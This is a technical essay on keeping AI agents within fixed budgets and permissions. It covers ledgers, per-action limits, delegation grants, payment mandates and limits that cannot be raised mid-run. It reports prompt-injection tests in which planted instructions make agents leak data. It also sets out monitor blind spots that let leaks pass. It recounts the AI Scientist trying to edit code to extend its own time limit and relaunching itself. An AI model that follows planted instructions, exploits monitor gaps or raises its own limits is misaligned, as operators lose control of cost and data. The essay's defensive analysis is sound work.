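The run has now made three payments on a budget of two, although every division of the budget obeyed the conservation rule. Waiting longer doesn't solve this, because the parent can't distinguish a request that never arrived from one whose reply is late. Zhu and Wang's system keeps the money out of circulation until the receiving service confirms either that the payment happened or that it never can. Every unit of the budget must then be in exactly one of six states:

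issued = available + in transit + reserved + uncertain + spent + written off.

If the confirmation never comes, the system writes off the money and the run has less to spend. That loss is reasonable when nobody can reverse the payments. For a model call that costs a few cents, counting the full reservation as spent has the same effect and is much simpler. Zhu and Wang tested their design with simulated crashes and automated checks of a formal model, but not with live AI agents.

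A shared budget also depends on the sub-agents having access to the ledger. If two sub-agents lose contact with the ledger and each other while one unit remains, letting both spend it could break the limit. The harness can make them wait or give each a share beforehand that it may spend while cut off. Zhu and Wang prove that the same unit cannot stay available to both without risking an overspend.

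The operator also has to decide who may approve transfers. If the parent agent can top up its sub-agents freely, it may keep giving more budget to a stuck one until the others have nothing left, which brings back the main weakness of the shared pot. Ye and Tan's scheme reduces this risk by returning only the unused budget of finished sub-agents, so a top-up cannot reduce the share of one that is still working.

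## Limits on actions, purchases and permissions

Money can move between sub-agents because a dollar is worth the same to each of them. Actions are much less interchangeable, but the code reviewer's sample budget allowed 50 calls to outside services, with a search and a deletion each counting as one call.

### Counting actions

A harness can enforce an action limit the way it enforces a spending limit. Counting is easier than pricing because each email adds exactly one to the count, so the harness doesn't need an estimate. If it counts each action before taking it, it won't exceed the limit.

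The limit can be as low as one action. In *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026) give the example of a user who asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and report one issue to a named software project. Their system, IntentCap, gives the agent permission to create one issue in that project, and the permission expires on first use.

A $5 spending limit caps the operator's charges at about $5, but a limit of 50 actions could allow almost no harm or a great deal. Suppose one action of type *k* can do at most *h*ₖ of damage and the agent may take *n*ₖ actions of that type. If damage adds up, the total is at most Σ *n*ₖ*h*ₖ. With a single limit of *N* for all types, the total can reach *N* times the largest *h*ₖ, because the agent could use all *N* actions on the most harmful type. If a wrongly deleted customer record costs $500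 and an unnecessary read costs a cent, a general limit of 50 actions allows $25,000 of damage, while limits of 49 reads and one deletion allow about $500. Damage can also exceed the sum of the individual harms, since losing one of two backups does little harm but losing both may destroy all the data.

Weights are one remedy. An operator could charge one point for a read, 20 for an email and 500 for a deletion, and give the run 1,000 points. But an agent that only needs to read could then still delete two records. Separate limits for each type of action prevent this. An assistant that sorts a mailbox might have these:

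| Action | Limit for the run | What the harness counts |
|---|---|---|
| Read email | 1,000 | Messages opened |
| Write drafts | 20 | Drafts saved |
| Send email | 3 | Recipients, from a list set at launch |
| Delete email | 0 | Messages deleted |

The harness has to count messages and recipients instead of calls, because one call can empty a folder or write to a whole mailing list. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) separates reading, creating, deleting, exporting and several other kinds of action into classes. Under its rules, a deletion must name its targets and can't use a wildcard, which would match many records at once, and an export needs limits such as a date range or a number of rows. Weights still make sense within a class, for example to count a large file as several small ones.

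### Permissions that can only narrow

Permissions aren't used up, so they need a different rule, usually that authority may shrink during a task but never grow. Telescript's permits already applied this rule to the agent, and *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI agents that delegate work.

In DelegateGuard, a trusted program outside the model turns the user's request into a grant when the task starts. The grant specifies the agent that holds it, the purpose, the kinds of data the agent may handle, the operations it may perform, the destinations it may send data to, and how many further levels of delegation it may start. A monitor, also outside the model, compares every proposed action with the grant and refuses the action if any detail doesn't match or someone has revoked the grant.

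Suppose a user asks for a summary of a confidential contract. The main agent may read and rewrite the text, delegate work, and send results to the user or to an internal destination. It asks a sub-agent to format the summary, and this sub-agent may only rewrite the text and send it to the user. The contract contains a hidden instruction to send the restrictive covenants to an outside web address first. Planting instructions in material that an agent will read is called prompt injection. If the sub-agent tries to follow the instruction, the monitor blocks the transfer because the sub-agent's grant doesn't include that address. The sub-agent can still send the summary to the user.

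Let *L* be the parent's permitted kinds of data, *O* its operations, *S* its destinations and *d* its remaining levels of delegation. The monitor lets the parent create a sub-agent with *L*′, *O*′, *S*′ and *d*′ only if

*L*′ ⊆ *L*, *O*′ ⊆ *O*, *S*′ ⊆ *S* and *d*′ < *d*,

and the sub-agent's purpose must also fall within the parent's. However long the chain of delegation gets, no agent in it can have a permission that was missing from the original grant.

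This rule is looser than the conservation rule for money, because a parent can give two sub-agents the same permission to send email but can't give them both the same dollar. An operator who wants at most three emails in total therefore has to divide that number among the sub-agents or count all their emails in one ledger. DelegateGuard has no such counts, so an agent can send any number of messages to a permitted destination.

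Tran-Truong and colleagues tested 45 attacks across five kinds of office work. The attacks used planted instructions to get a model to send data to an outside address, give a sub-agent more authority than its parent, or act after the user had cancelled the task. Two small open models followed the instructions in 42 and 44 of the 45 cases, and the monitor blocked every attempt. This mainly confirms that the software works as designed, because every attack involved an action outside the grant or after its cancellation.

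A longer test, in which agents exchanged messages and could retry after a refusal, is more informative. Data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked runs without the monitor and in nine with it. All 45 ordinary tasks still finished with the monitor running. All nine leaks involved code review, where the agent's normal output is a comment that outsiders can read.

Much of this protection doesn't require delegated grants. In a similar test with scripted agents, a plain list of permitted destinations had the same leak rate as DelegateGuard, 20 percent. The list failed against two other kinds of attack, in which a sub-agent acted after cancellation or sent the wrong data to a permitted destination. DelegateGuard blocked all five attacks of each kind.

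The results also depend heavily on the original grant. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one outside web address for convenience, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded. When they left out the permission to send data, the monitor blocked all 45 ordinary tasks. If nobody can widen the grant during a run, the operator can't add the missing permission until the next run.

### Turning a request into a grant

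Companies often give an agent broad access because it does many kinds of work, while each request needs only a small part of that access. In Zhu and Wang's design, software derives a short-lived certificate from the user's own message, ignoring attachments and anything else the agent reads, and hides every tool the certificate doesn't cover. This can shorten the agent's tool list but can't add a tool the company hadn't already allowed.

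Hiding tools is not enough, because an agent can misuse the ones that remain. If the user asks for a new entry of 23.50, the certificate should permit one entry of about that amount, and the software should refuse an entry of 2,350. In a pilot with 54 attack tasks, three open models proposed unsafe actions in 50 to 93 percent of cases when they saw all the tools, and in 44 to 70 percent when they saw the shorter list. A check on the contents of each call rejected all the remaining unsafe proposals.

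The scheme can guarantee that a certificate never exceeds the company's permissions, whatever the model writes, but not that it matches the request, because that depends on how well the software interprets the user's words. The models correctly identified the general kind of action in 73 to 85 percent of cases, but the exact records in only 18 to 58 percent.

These errors affected the full test. In 198 trials with attacks or ambiguous requests, the system accepted 40 unsafe drafts, 24 of which contained an inflated amount that the certificate didn't rule out. The system carried out none of the 40, but this is weak evidence of safety because it didn't complete any of the 108 ordinary tasks directly either. It produced a draft for a person to review in 36 of those tasks, and most of the others failed because the model wrote a faulty tool call. Zhu and Wang also applied stricter checks to the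 recorded trials, which would have rejected all 40 unsafe drafts but reduced the useful ones from 36 to 15.

IntentCap avoids some misreadings by tracking where each detail of an action came from. The project's name must be copied from something the user wrote, so a name hidden in a PDF can't replace it. Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 security-related events from existing tests, and the system accepted no unsafe action. When they removed the distinctions between sources, it accepted 94 percent of the events it should have refused. They have not yet tested the system against attackers who adapt to it.

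Some requests don't contain enough detail for a narrow grant at launch. For example, a user might ask an agent to find duplicate records, show them, and delete whichever one the user approves. Zhu and Wang would issue one certificate for reading and another for deletion once the user has chosen. The second certificate stays within the company's permissions but adds authority during the task, so the grant isn't fixed in the sense used here. To keep it fixed, the operator could include one deletion in the original grant, conditional on the user's approval. The approval would then activate a permission that the run already had. Alternatively, the first run could end with the list of duplicates, and a second run could delete the approved record.

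### Withdrawing a permission

A fixed grant cannot be increased during the run, but the operator can still reduce it by withdrawing a permission. The withdrawal must apply to actions that the agent has already prepared. In DelegateGuard, revoking an agent's grant also revokes the grants of all its sub-agents, including those still waiting to start.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines 17 security faults that the makers of three agent products had fixed. In 12, the user's approval didn't cover what the agent actually did. In the other five, the approval remained valid after something it depended on had changed, such as the contents of an approved script.

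The remedy is to check the permission in the same step as the action. Santos-Grueiro had coding agents fix bugs and publish the fixes, but withdrew approval before they published. A service that checked only whether the code had changed published all 12 fixes to the live system, while one that checked the approval at the moment of publication published none there. In 11 of the 12 cases, the agent then published to a test system, which its instructions named as a fallback and which it had separate permission to use. A refusal therefore doesn't have to end the run if the operator has approved an alternative in advance.

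Permissions should also end with the run. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, warns that a stored credential can keep granting access long after the user meant it to lapse. Agents that start every task from scratch avoid this problem.

### Purchases with a maximum

For purchases, a payment company can enforce the limit instead of the harness. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes a Google-backed standard in which the user signs a document called a mandate and the agent then shops alone. According to AP2's *Payment Mandate*, the user can set a maximum for each payment, a total budget, a maximum number of payments, a list of sellers and an expiry time. In one example, the mandate allows a payment of up to $200 to a single shop within an hour, and the agent uses it for a $199 purchase.

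The company that supplies the payment details checks the mandate before releasing them, and so does any card network involved. The shop checks a separate mandate for the goods, which can limit the items and their quantities, according to AP2's *Checkout Mandate*. All these checks must run in ordinary code, even at companies that use AI for other parts of the sale.

A total budget is harder to enforce than a maximum for one payment, because somebody has to add up the earlier payments. AP2 requires that the new payment plus all the previous ones stay within the budget. But a mandate can allow several payment methods, and the company behind each may see only its own share of the spending. Without a common record, each company could allow the full amount, as happened with the two processes in Microsoft's test system. FARIGATE, a small vendor's tool for checking agents' payments, records the total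 budget and the limit on repeat payments but doesn't enforce them yet, although enforcement is planned.

The agent can't raise the maximum, because changing the figure would invalidate the user's signature, but the user can sign a new mandate. In AP2's *Flow Examples*, the shop or the payment provider can also send a purchase back for direct approval when the existing mandate doesn't settle whether to allow it. A company that wants a fixed budget therefore has to rule out new mandates and direct approvals until the run ends.

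The payment processor Stripe offers a token that works for one seller. In Stripe's *Create a SharedPaymentIssuedToken*, the request that creates the token sets its maximum amount and expiry, which are $10 and 24 hours in one sample. Stripe enforces both limits. According to the billing firm Lago, when a token reaches its limit, Stripe rejects the payment and the customer has to attach a new token.

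In Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent*, the agent creates the payment token and sets its maximum to the total of the purchase, so the limit protects the buyer from the seller more than from the agent. The agent can create any number of tokens, even if each one has a strict limit. For a fixed budget, the operator would need software outside the model to create the tokens and keep a total across them.

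Dakota, a payments firm, caps the amount and number of an agent's payments, for each payee and overall. It counts scheduled payments toward these caps before they go out, much as a harness reserves money for a model call. But the caps apply to a period such as a month, so a run that continues into the next period gets a new allowance.

### What checks on single actions miss

An agent's permitted actions can add up to something its user never authorised. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Local Allow, Global Deny* with a calendar assistant whose user had agreed to share a limited amount of information. Each disclosure was acceptable by itself, but together they could exceed that limit. An agent running the open model Qwen3-30B exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that compared each action with the purpose of the task reduced this only to 20, a difference that could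 easily be chance. A guard that kept a running total of the disclosures reduced it to zero without blocking any of 120 harmless runs. A second model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit, even without a guard.

Running totals can't help when a single permitted action is harmful, which explains the nine leaks in DelegateGuard's code review test. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that the same weakness affects any monitor that checks who is acting, for what purpose, with what kind of data, by which operation and to which destination, but ignores the content and volume of the message. If such a monitor permits a harmless comment on a public page, it must also permit a comment containing a secret, because everything it checks can be the same in both cases.

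A limit on the number or length of comments would reduce how much could leak, but a single comment can reveal a password. A monitor that reads the content can block the secret. The one in Tran-Truong and colleagues' comparison stopped every leak, but it also blocked four of the five ordinary tasks, because those tasks legitimately passed confidential material to the user or to an internal record. It is safer not to give an unattended agent both confidential data and a public destination in the same run.

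Even a monitor that records everything in a run cannot detect some violations. Suppose the calendar assistant may reveal which times are free but not why the others are busy. In one run, the user has an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers the first free time. In another, the meeting is a confidential interview and the free times are the same, but the assistant offers the second. Both offers are permitted, but if the interview caused the difference, the choice of time reveals something about it.

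Pandey and colleagues express the user's wishes as a rule about pairs of runs. If the request and the free times are the same in both, the assistant's offer must be the same too. A single run can't break this rule, so a monitor that sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm will miss every violation, however capable it is. When nine language models judged runs from pairs that broke the rule, one action at a time, eight approved every step and the ninth flagged these runs about as rarely as harmless ones. When the same models saw both runs together, eight found the violation in all 30 trials and one found it in 17.

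The proof doesn't show that agents often leak information this way. Pandey and colleagues looked for such leaks in 80 trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and found none. An operator who is still concerned can compare runs afterwards or accept some false alarms. Giving the assistant only the list of free times at launch is simpler, because a reason it has never seen can't affect what it offers.

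## What makes a limit impossible to raise during a run

A budget for money or time, like a narrow grant at launch, protects the operator only if nobody expands it during the run. Preventing an increase means protecting the spending record and the price list as well as the limit itself. A run can also continue past its budget if someone resets the record of past spending to zero, leaves some calls out of it, or lowers the prices that the harness uses to calculate costs. If someone halves every price on the list, a run with a $5 budget can spend $10.

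How firmly a limit holds during a run depends on where the software stores the limit and the usage count, who can change them, when a change takes effect, and whether anyone can reset or suspend the count.

### What the agent can write to

In 2024 the Japanese company Sakana AI introduced the AI Scientist, a system that used language models to do machine-learning research. It devised experiments, edited and ran the code for them, and wrote papers about the results for about $15 each. In one run, the experiments took too long and hit the time limit. The system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the code faster. In another run, it edited the program to launch itself, which made the program call itself endlessly. Some commentators took these incidents as early signs of an AI system seeking resources for itself.

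A later reading of the released code suggests a more ordinary explanation. At this stage the system's job was to edit a file containing the experiment, and the attempted change appears to be in that file. The harness was a separate program that the system apparently couldn't edit, and in the released version it enforces the time limit. An earlier version seems to have also had a time limit in the experiment file. The released instructions don't mention the limit or prohibit changing it. This reconstruction is uncertain because the screenshots of the incident don't match any of the published logs.

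The effect of the model's edit depended on where the limit was, whatever the model intended. The edit could have given the run more time if the limit was in the experiment file, but would have achieved nothing if the limit was in the harness. An agent can remove a limit without wanting more resources, just by making a shallow attempt to fix a timeout message. Any limit in a file that the agent can edit is therefore only advisory.

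Sakana AI recommends sandboxing, or running the agent's code in an isolated environment. This protects a budget only if the limit, the ledger and the price list stay outside that environment. In one of Docker's examples, the user sets a 15-minute limit in a configuration file for an unattended agent with command-line access. If the agent can write to that file, it could raise the limit for the next run, even if the current run has already loaded the old limit.

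Passwords and keys need the same care. An agent that finds the operator's key to a model provider could bypass the harness and call the provider directly. If the platform lets the operator change budgets with such a key, the agent could also raise its own budget.

### Who may raise the limit

Since the 1980s, Unix operating systems have given each running program, or process, two limits on a resource such as memory or processor time. GNU's *Limiting Resource Usage* calls them the current and maximum limits, though most programmers call them soft and hard. The system enforces the current limit, which the process can raise as far as the maximum. The process can lower its maximum, but only the superuser, the account with full control of the machine, can raise it.

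According to Linux man-pages' *getrlimit(2)*, an ordinary process can lower its maximum resource limit, but an attempt to raise it again fails with an error. The Open Group's standard for Unix-like systems (2024) requires the same behaviour.

Suppose a process has a current limit of 50 seconds of processor time and a maximum of 60. At 50 seconds, Linux sends a signal that normally ends the process. A program can catch the signal and use the remaining time to save its work. Linux repeats the signal every second and kills the process at 60 seconds.

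A Unix process can't get a higher maximum by starting another process, because the new one inherits the same limits. But the limit on processor time applies to each process separately, so ten processes with a 60-second limit could use 600 seconds in total. Giving every sub-agent its own copy of a budget has the same weakness.

The rule also doesn't restrict the machine's owner, who can use the superuser account to raise the limits of a process that is already running. An agent that runs as superuser can do the same, so operators should give it an ordinary account. Linux checks this privilege against the main system's accounts, so an agent that is superuser only within a container with its own accounts can't raise its maximum.

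Slurm, a program that schedules jobs on supercomputers, applies a similar rule to people. Researchers can lower the time limit on their own running jobs, but only a privileged user can raise it, according to SchedMD, which develops Slurm. Chacko (2015), in *Feature request*, asked for a way to relax this rule at the US National Institutes of Health, where many users ran genomics jobs whose length was hard to predict. A job could run for three days and approach its limit, and if no administrator responded in time, Slurm would kill it and the work would be lost.

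Moe Jette, a Slurm developer, offered a patch that let users change their limits freely, but warned that they could abuse it. Chacko wanted users to be able to extend jobs only up to the centre's existing maximum. Jette replied that this was still open to abuse, because Slurm starts short jobs early when they fit into gaps in the schedule. A user could request a short time, start ahead of others and then extend the job, delaying everyone still waiting. Chacko shared the concern but didn't know how often users would do this, and had to weigh it against the work of answering requests. The ticket was still open at its last update, in April 2025.

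### Lowering now and raising next time

A fixed budget needs an asymmetric rule: the operator may stop the run or lower its limit at any time, but an increase applies only to the next run. One way to implement this is for the harness to use the lowest limit anyone has set since the run began. If *B*(*s*) is the figure on file at time *s*, with the run starting at time 0, the limit in force at time *t* is

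*B*\*(*t*) = min *B*(*s*) over all *s* from 0 to *t*.

If a run starts with a $5 limit and the operator lowers it to $3 and later enters $8, the limit for that run stays at $3. The next run starts with a limit of $8.

This version is stricter than it needs to be. An operator who lowers the limit to $0.50 instead of $4.50 can't correct the mistake, even though restoring the original $5 wouldn't let the run spend more than it was first allowed. A less strict design could use two limits, as Unix does. The operator could fix the maximum at $5 and set the current limit at $3, then review the work before releasing the last $2. The budget would still be fixed, because the total could never exceed $5.

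Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on many computers, runs programs in groups called pods, which can have deadlines. According to its documentation page *Pods*, a user can add a deadline to a running pod that has none, or shorten an existing one, but can't lengthen it. Editing the template from which the system creates pods doesn't directly affect existing pods. The page lists no exception for administrators, so the rule restricts the operator as well as the program. However, users can change a running pod's memory and processor time, so locking one resource doesn't lock the others.

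Anthropic's platform blocks budget changes during a run only when the operator makes them through a deployment, which is a saved arrangement for starting sessions. A deployment's new budget applies only to later sessions, but the operator can still change a running session's budget directly.

The platform's rules for individual sessions are almost the reverse of what a fixed budget needs. The operator can remove a session's budget, which leaves the session permanently unlimited, but can't add a budget to a session that started without one, even though that would only restrict it.

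The rule also has to cover a new limit that is lower than what the run has already spent. Anthropic rejects such a change, so the operator has to stop the session another way. Linux accepts a current limit below what is already in use and prevents any further growth. This is better for a fixed budget, because an operator who enters $2 after the run has spent $3 almost certainly wants it to stop.

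### Resetting or suspending the count

A limit that nobody can raise is of little use if the count of spending can go back to zero. Suppose a harness keeps the count only in memory and crashes when the run has spent $4.90 of its $5. If the harness restarts and continues the run with the count at zero, total spending can reach $9.90. The harness therefore has to keep the count in permanent storage, along with a record of whether the run has stopped.

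leash, a small open-source tool that meters an agent's model calls, works this way. If it crashes and restarts with the same database, the run keeps its totals, and one that was over budget remains stopped. The agent and the ledger need separate storage permissions too, since an agent that can delete the database can erase its own spending.

Suspending the count is harmless if the work stops as well. Slurm doesn't count the time a job spends suspended against its time limit, but the job's processes aren't running during that time. If work continues while the count is suspended, the run can exceed its limit. For example, a run with a $2 limit that makes $1.50 of uncounted calls can spend $3.50.

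Inspect, UK AISI's testing software, allows this second kind of suspension. A developer can mark a block of code so that the money, tokens, model calls and working time it uses don't count toward the limits. Inspect does this automatically for some of its own safety checks, such as a model that reviews tool calls. The reported cost can therefore exceed the limit. This suits tests because a more expensive check shouldn't leave the tested agent with less to spend. An operator who wants to limit the whole bill needs to count the checks' spending as well as the agent's. Limits on clock time and the number of messages still apply during these checks.

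A program can accidentally loosen a limit by nesting another inside it. In Inspect, token usage counts toward both the inner and outer limits, so the inner limit can't relax the outer one. But Inspect checks only the innermost message limit, so an inner block set to have no message limit temporarily removes an outer limit of 50. Token limits are the better model for a fixed budget because code for one part of a task can't increase the budget for the whole task.

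Only code in Inspect's own process can suspend the working-time limit, so the developer can do it but an agent running in a sandbox can't. A developer who chooses the exempt calls before the run is defining what the budget covers. But the limit is no longer fixed if the developer's code can exempt more calls once the budget runs short.

### Three strengths of lock

Locks differ in whom they restrict. The weakest useful lock prevents only the agent from raising its limit. The Unix maximum does this for an agent with an ordinary account, and so does a payment mandate that the agent can't alter without invalidating the user's signature. This is enough to limit a runaway agent that nobody is watching.

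A stronger lock also restricts the operator, who has to end the run to get a higher limit. A deadline on a Kubernetes pod works like this. But the operator usually controls the software, and someone who can rewrite the harness or edit its database can probably still raise the limit. This takes far more effort than clicking a button, and other staff may notice.

The strongest lock leaves the operator no technical way to raise the limit, so only an outside party could. A researcher who submits a job to a shared supercomputer is in this position. In SchedMD's *timelimit beyond 10 days for single job* (2023), a support engineer shows Slurm rejecting an ordinary user's request to extend a job from one hour to two, and explains that an administrator can bypass the restriction.

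A budget controlled by an outside party is fixed only if that party refuses all increases until the run ends or has no means of granting them. At the National Institutes of Health, users asked administrators for more time often enough that answering them had become a burden, so the limits were negotiable in practice.

Separating the roles within one company has the same weakness. Anthropic's *Set a spend limit* covers Claude Tag, which lets employees give Claude work in Slack. When the company reaches its monthly limit, Claude stops and tells the employee who made the request that it couldn't finish. The employee can't raise the limit but can ask an administrator to raise it, and an administrator can change it at any time.

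### What current products do at the limit

Agent products differ most clearly in what they do after the money runs out. The comparison below includes the controls described in Snowflake's *Resource budgets for Cortex Agents*, which covers agents that companies run on Snowflake's data platform.

| Product | What happens at the limit | How the work can continue | Fixed budget? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docker | The run stops for good | The user edits the configuration or starts a new session | Nearly |
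| Anthropic sessions | The session pauses | The operator raises or removes the cap | No |
| Microsoft's TokenOps | The software refuses all further calls | The operator resumes the run | No |
| Snowflake | A procedure withdraws access, up to eight hours late | An administrator restores access | No |
| Inspect (UK AISI) | The test item ends and receives a score | It can't, but some earlier calls may not have counted | Only if no code suspends the count |

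Docker's design comes closest to a limit that cannot be raised during a run. The software offers to continue a run that reaches its limit on rounds, but not one that exceeds its budget. The budget message names the configuration line that the user would have to change. Docker's documentation doesn't specify whether the user can reopen the stopped session with a higher budget. An operator who wants a fixed budget should prevent this and apply the higher budget only to new sessions.

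Anthropic's sessions have a hard limit, but it is designed so that it can be raised during a run. In the run that Avilla logged, the session had a cap of ten cents and paused at 12 cents. Avilla raised the cap to $5, and the agent continued from where it had stopped, without a new message. It finished after spending $1.83, over 18 times the original cap. Avilla also describes a notification that lets a supervisor program decide whether to raise the cap when a session reaches it. If the program always raises the cap, the budget limits spending no more than the prepaid wallet that refilled itself.

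An operator can still build a fixed budget on this platform by keeping the key that changes budgets away from everyone involved in the run. A small program could hold the key and allow only reductions to the budget. When a session reached its cap, the program would save any finished files and archive the session.

TokenOps needs a smaller change. The operator could disable the resume command for runs that halted on cost and keep it for runs halted by a false alarm. TokenOps can halt a run for several reasons, including a suspected loop of repeated actions, and it records the reason. Resuming after a false alarm doesn't raise the budget if there is still money left, but resuming a run that has spent everything makes sense only if it may spend more. Microsoft already keeps language models out of these decisions, because a model should not decide whether to stop itself.

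Snowflake expects companies to exceed some budgets, for example during earnings season. An administrator can set actions at thresholds of up to 500 percent of the monthly limit. In Snowflake's example, the software withdraws access at 100 percent, an administrator restores it for selected users, and the software withdraws it again at 200 percent. With a monthly limit of 10,000 credits, the second stop would come at 20,000. That stop may come late, because the software checks spending only periodically and may take eight hours to act, or two with a faster setting. These controls suit a department's monthly spending, but they can't hold a single run to a fixed budget.

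## Why a limit that cannot be raised is more credible

An operator who raises the limit after the money runs out may be making a sensible decision. Suppose a finished task is worth $9 to a company, the run has used its $6 limit, and the agent needs another $5 to finish. The first $6 is gone either way, so the company gains $4 by spending $5 more to get $9 of value. But the whole task costs $11, so the company loses $2 overall. An operator who had known the full cost at the start would not have launched it.

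Let *v* be the value of the finished task, *s* the amount already spent and *k* the cost of finishing. The task is worth finishing if *v* > *k*, but it was worth starting only if *v* > *s* + *k*. If *v* is between *k* and *s* + *k*, a reasonable operator will pay to finish a task that was not worth starting.

If the agent spends the extra $5 and then needs $5 more, a second increase also appears to gain $4. After three increases, the company has spent $21 on a task worth $9, although each increase looked right at the time. A careful operator would eventually stop trusting the estimates, but nobody can predict when.

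This differs from the sunk-cost fallacy, in which people continue because of what they have already spent. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025) describes the broader tendency, called escalation of commitment, to persist with a plan despite bad results. The operator here correctly ignores the $6, and an AI approver would probably do the same. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), mentioning an earlier investment changed the choices of the open model gpt-oss-120B by less than two percentage points, compared with about 35 points in people. But a model that ignores past spending would still approve the $5, because finishing is worth more than that.

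### The soft budget constraint

Economists studied this problem in the state-owned firms of Eastern Europe. *The Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, 1986) describes firms that can overspend because someone else, usually the state, will cover the excess through subsidies, tax exemptions or easy credit. The more likely a firm thinks a rescue is, the softer its budget, so a soft budget can affect the firm's decisions long before any rescue takes place.

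Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin later explained why a funder would keep paying for rescues. Maskin (1996), in *Theories of the soft budget-constraint*, gives a short version of their model:

1. An entrepreneur asks a bank for one unit of capital. A fast project needs only that unit, while a slow one needs a second unit later. The entrepreneur knows which kind it is, but the bank doesn't.
2. The bank lends the first unit and then discovers the project's speed. By this point it can't recover the money, and an unfinished project returns nothing.
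3. If the project is slow, the bank decides whether to lend the second unit. Stopping means a loss of 1. If π is the bank's total profit from financing the project to the end, it continues whenever π > −1, even if π is negative.
4. Entrepreneurs benefit personally from a finished project, for example through their reputation, and lose from an unfinished one. Those with slow projects expect the second loan, so they apply for the first.

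Only the fast projects are profitable, but the bank ends up financing both kinds.

Suppose a unit is $1 million and a successful slow project returns $3 million. The bank can raise the probability of success, *p*, by supervising the project, at a cost of 2*p*² million dollars. Its best choice is *p* = 0.75, which gives an expected return of $2.25 million for $1.125 million of supervision. The difference of $1.125 million is more than the second million, so the bank gains by lending it, although it loses $875,000 on the project as a whole.

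Now suppose the capital is divided between two banks with $1 million each. The first bank can't make the second loan, so the entrepreneur must ask the second bank. That bank can't observe how well the first supervises the project, and can only ask for a share of the return. The first bank then keeps less of any success, so it supervises less. With an equal split, the first bank would choose *p* = 0.375, and the second would expect to get back only $562,500 of its $1 million. No other split gives the second bank more, so it refuses. Entrepreneurs with slow projects foresee the refusal and don't apply. The limit is credible because neither bank has enough money to make both loans, so it doesn't depend on anyone being strict.

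Funders find it even harder to refuse a project more money when they care about more than profit. Maskin and Xu (2001), in *Soft Budget Constraint Theories*, point out that a government that also cares about jobs has more reason to rescue a slow project. Similarly, a manager who has promised a customer the agent's report has more reason to raise the agent's budget.

### What changes when nobody can raise the limit

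In the $9 example, a fixed budget makes the company lose $6 on an unfinished task instead of $2 on a finished one. The benefit has to come from other tasks that people no longer start. Each task the limit stops costs the company an extra $4, and each similar task that nobody submits saves $2, so the limit saves money overall only if it discourages more than two such tasks for every one it stops. It is worth more when runs would keep needing another $5, because it also prevents the later losses.

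This works only if someone responds to the limit. In the bank model, that person is the entrepreneur, who knows the project and chooses whether to apply. An AI agent usually doesn't choose its task. As Ye and Tan point out, software halts a short-lived agent that exceeds its budget, and responsibility falls on whoever or whatever divided up the resources. The closest equivalent to the entrepreneur is usually the employee who submits the task. An employee who expects that the limit won't be raised might narrow the request, try a small sample first, or have the agent do the most valuable part early.

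The employee must also suspect that the task could overrun, know that the limit is locked, and lose something if the run fails. Suppose a finished task is worth *g* to the employee personally and an unfinished one costs *l* in wasted time and embarrassment. If the chance of a rescue is *r*, submitting a task that will overrun pays when

*r* > *l* / (*g* + *l*).

If *g* and *l* are equal, any chance above 50 percent is enough. A limit can therefore deter such tasks without being perfectly firm. But if the employee loses nothing when a run fails, even a completely firm limit won't deter these tasks, and the company gets more unfinished work.

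Future agents might respond to the chance of a budget increase, for example by working less economically when they expect one. Current agents don't respond reliably even to the size of their budget. *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026) gave GPT-5.4 questions that required a resource-intensive research tool. The full research path took about 322 units, but the model used the tool in none of the 115 tasks with a budget of 202 units, one with 370 and three with 644. On easier questions that didn't need the tool, Gemini used it in 1.4 percent of tasks with the smallest budget and 19.4 percent with the largest. These tests didn't vary the chance of a budget increase, so they are only indirect evidence of how agents would respond to it.

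Telling the agent about the limit still takes little effort. The instructions in *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) warn the agent that the harness will stop when its time or money runs out, and give it commands for checking what remains.

### When some tasks deserve more

Any firm limit will also stop some tasks that deserve more money. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) studies how much freedom to leave a person who will later know more but also be tempted to overspend. Its main example is saving for retirement, but it also applies the model to a government that understands the need for public services better than its citizens do and wants to spend more on those services than the citizens would.

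Full freedom would be best if the later decision maker had no bias, and fixing the exact amount in advance would be best if circumstances never changed. When there is both bias and uncertainty, and needs have an upper bound, Amador and colleagues prove that the best rule always holds the people with the greatest needs to the same maximum. Under a further condition, the best rule is a cap with complete freedom below it.

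Suppose a company's tasks deserve between $2 and $10 of model use, with every amount equally likely, and the teams running them always want to spend 25 percent more than the task deserves. If the benefit of spending grows logarithmically, so that each extra dollar adds less than the last, the best cap equals the average amount deserved by the tasks it affects:

cap = E[*θ* | *θ* ≥ 0.8 × cap],

where *θ* is the amount a task deserves. This gives a cap of $8.33. Tasks that deserve less than $6.67 never reach it, and those above average $8.33.

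| The task deserves | The team would spend | With the cap |
|---|---|---|
| $5.00 | $6.25 | $6.25 |
| $7.00 | $8.75 | $8.33 |
| $10.00 | $12.50 | $8.33 |

The $10 task gets too little, and the company accepts this because it can't distinguish that task from the $7 one. Only the teams know how much their tasks should get, and both would ask for more than that. In this model, the company also gains nothing by dictating spending below the cap, since that would ignore what the teams know.

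The further condition is that large needs must not become rare too quickly. Let *f*(*θ*) be the relative frequency of tasks that deserve *θ*, and let β measure the bias, with β = 1 meaning none. A simple cap is best if, for all needs too small to reach the cap,

*θf*′(*θ*)/*f*(*θ*) ≥ −(2 − β)/(1 − β).

In the example β is 0.8, so the right-hand side is −6. The condition holds if a one percent increase in the amount deserved reduces the frequency by at most about six percent. If the condition fails, a more complicated rule does better, such as a cap combined with a ban on certain amounts below it.

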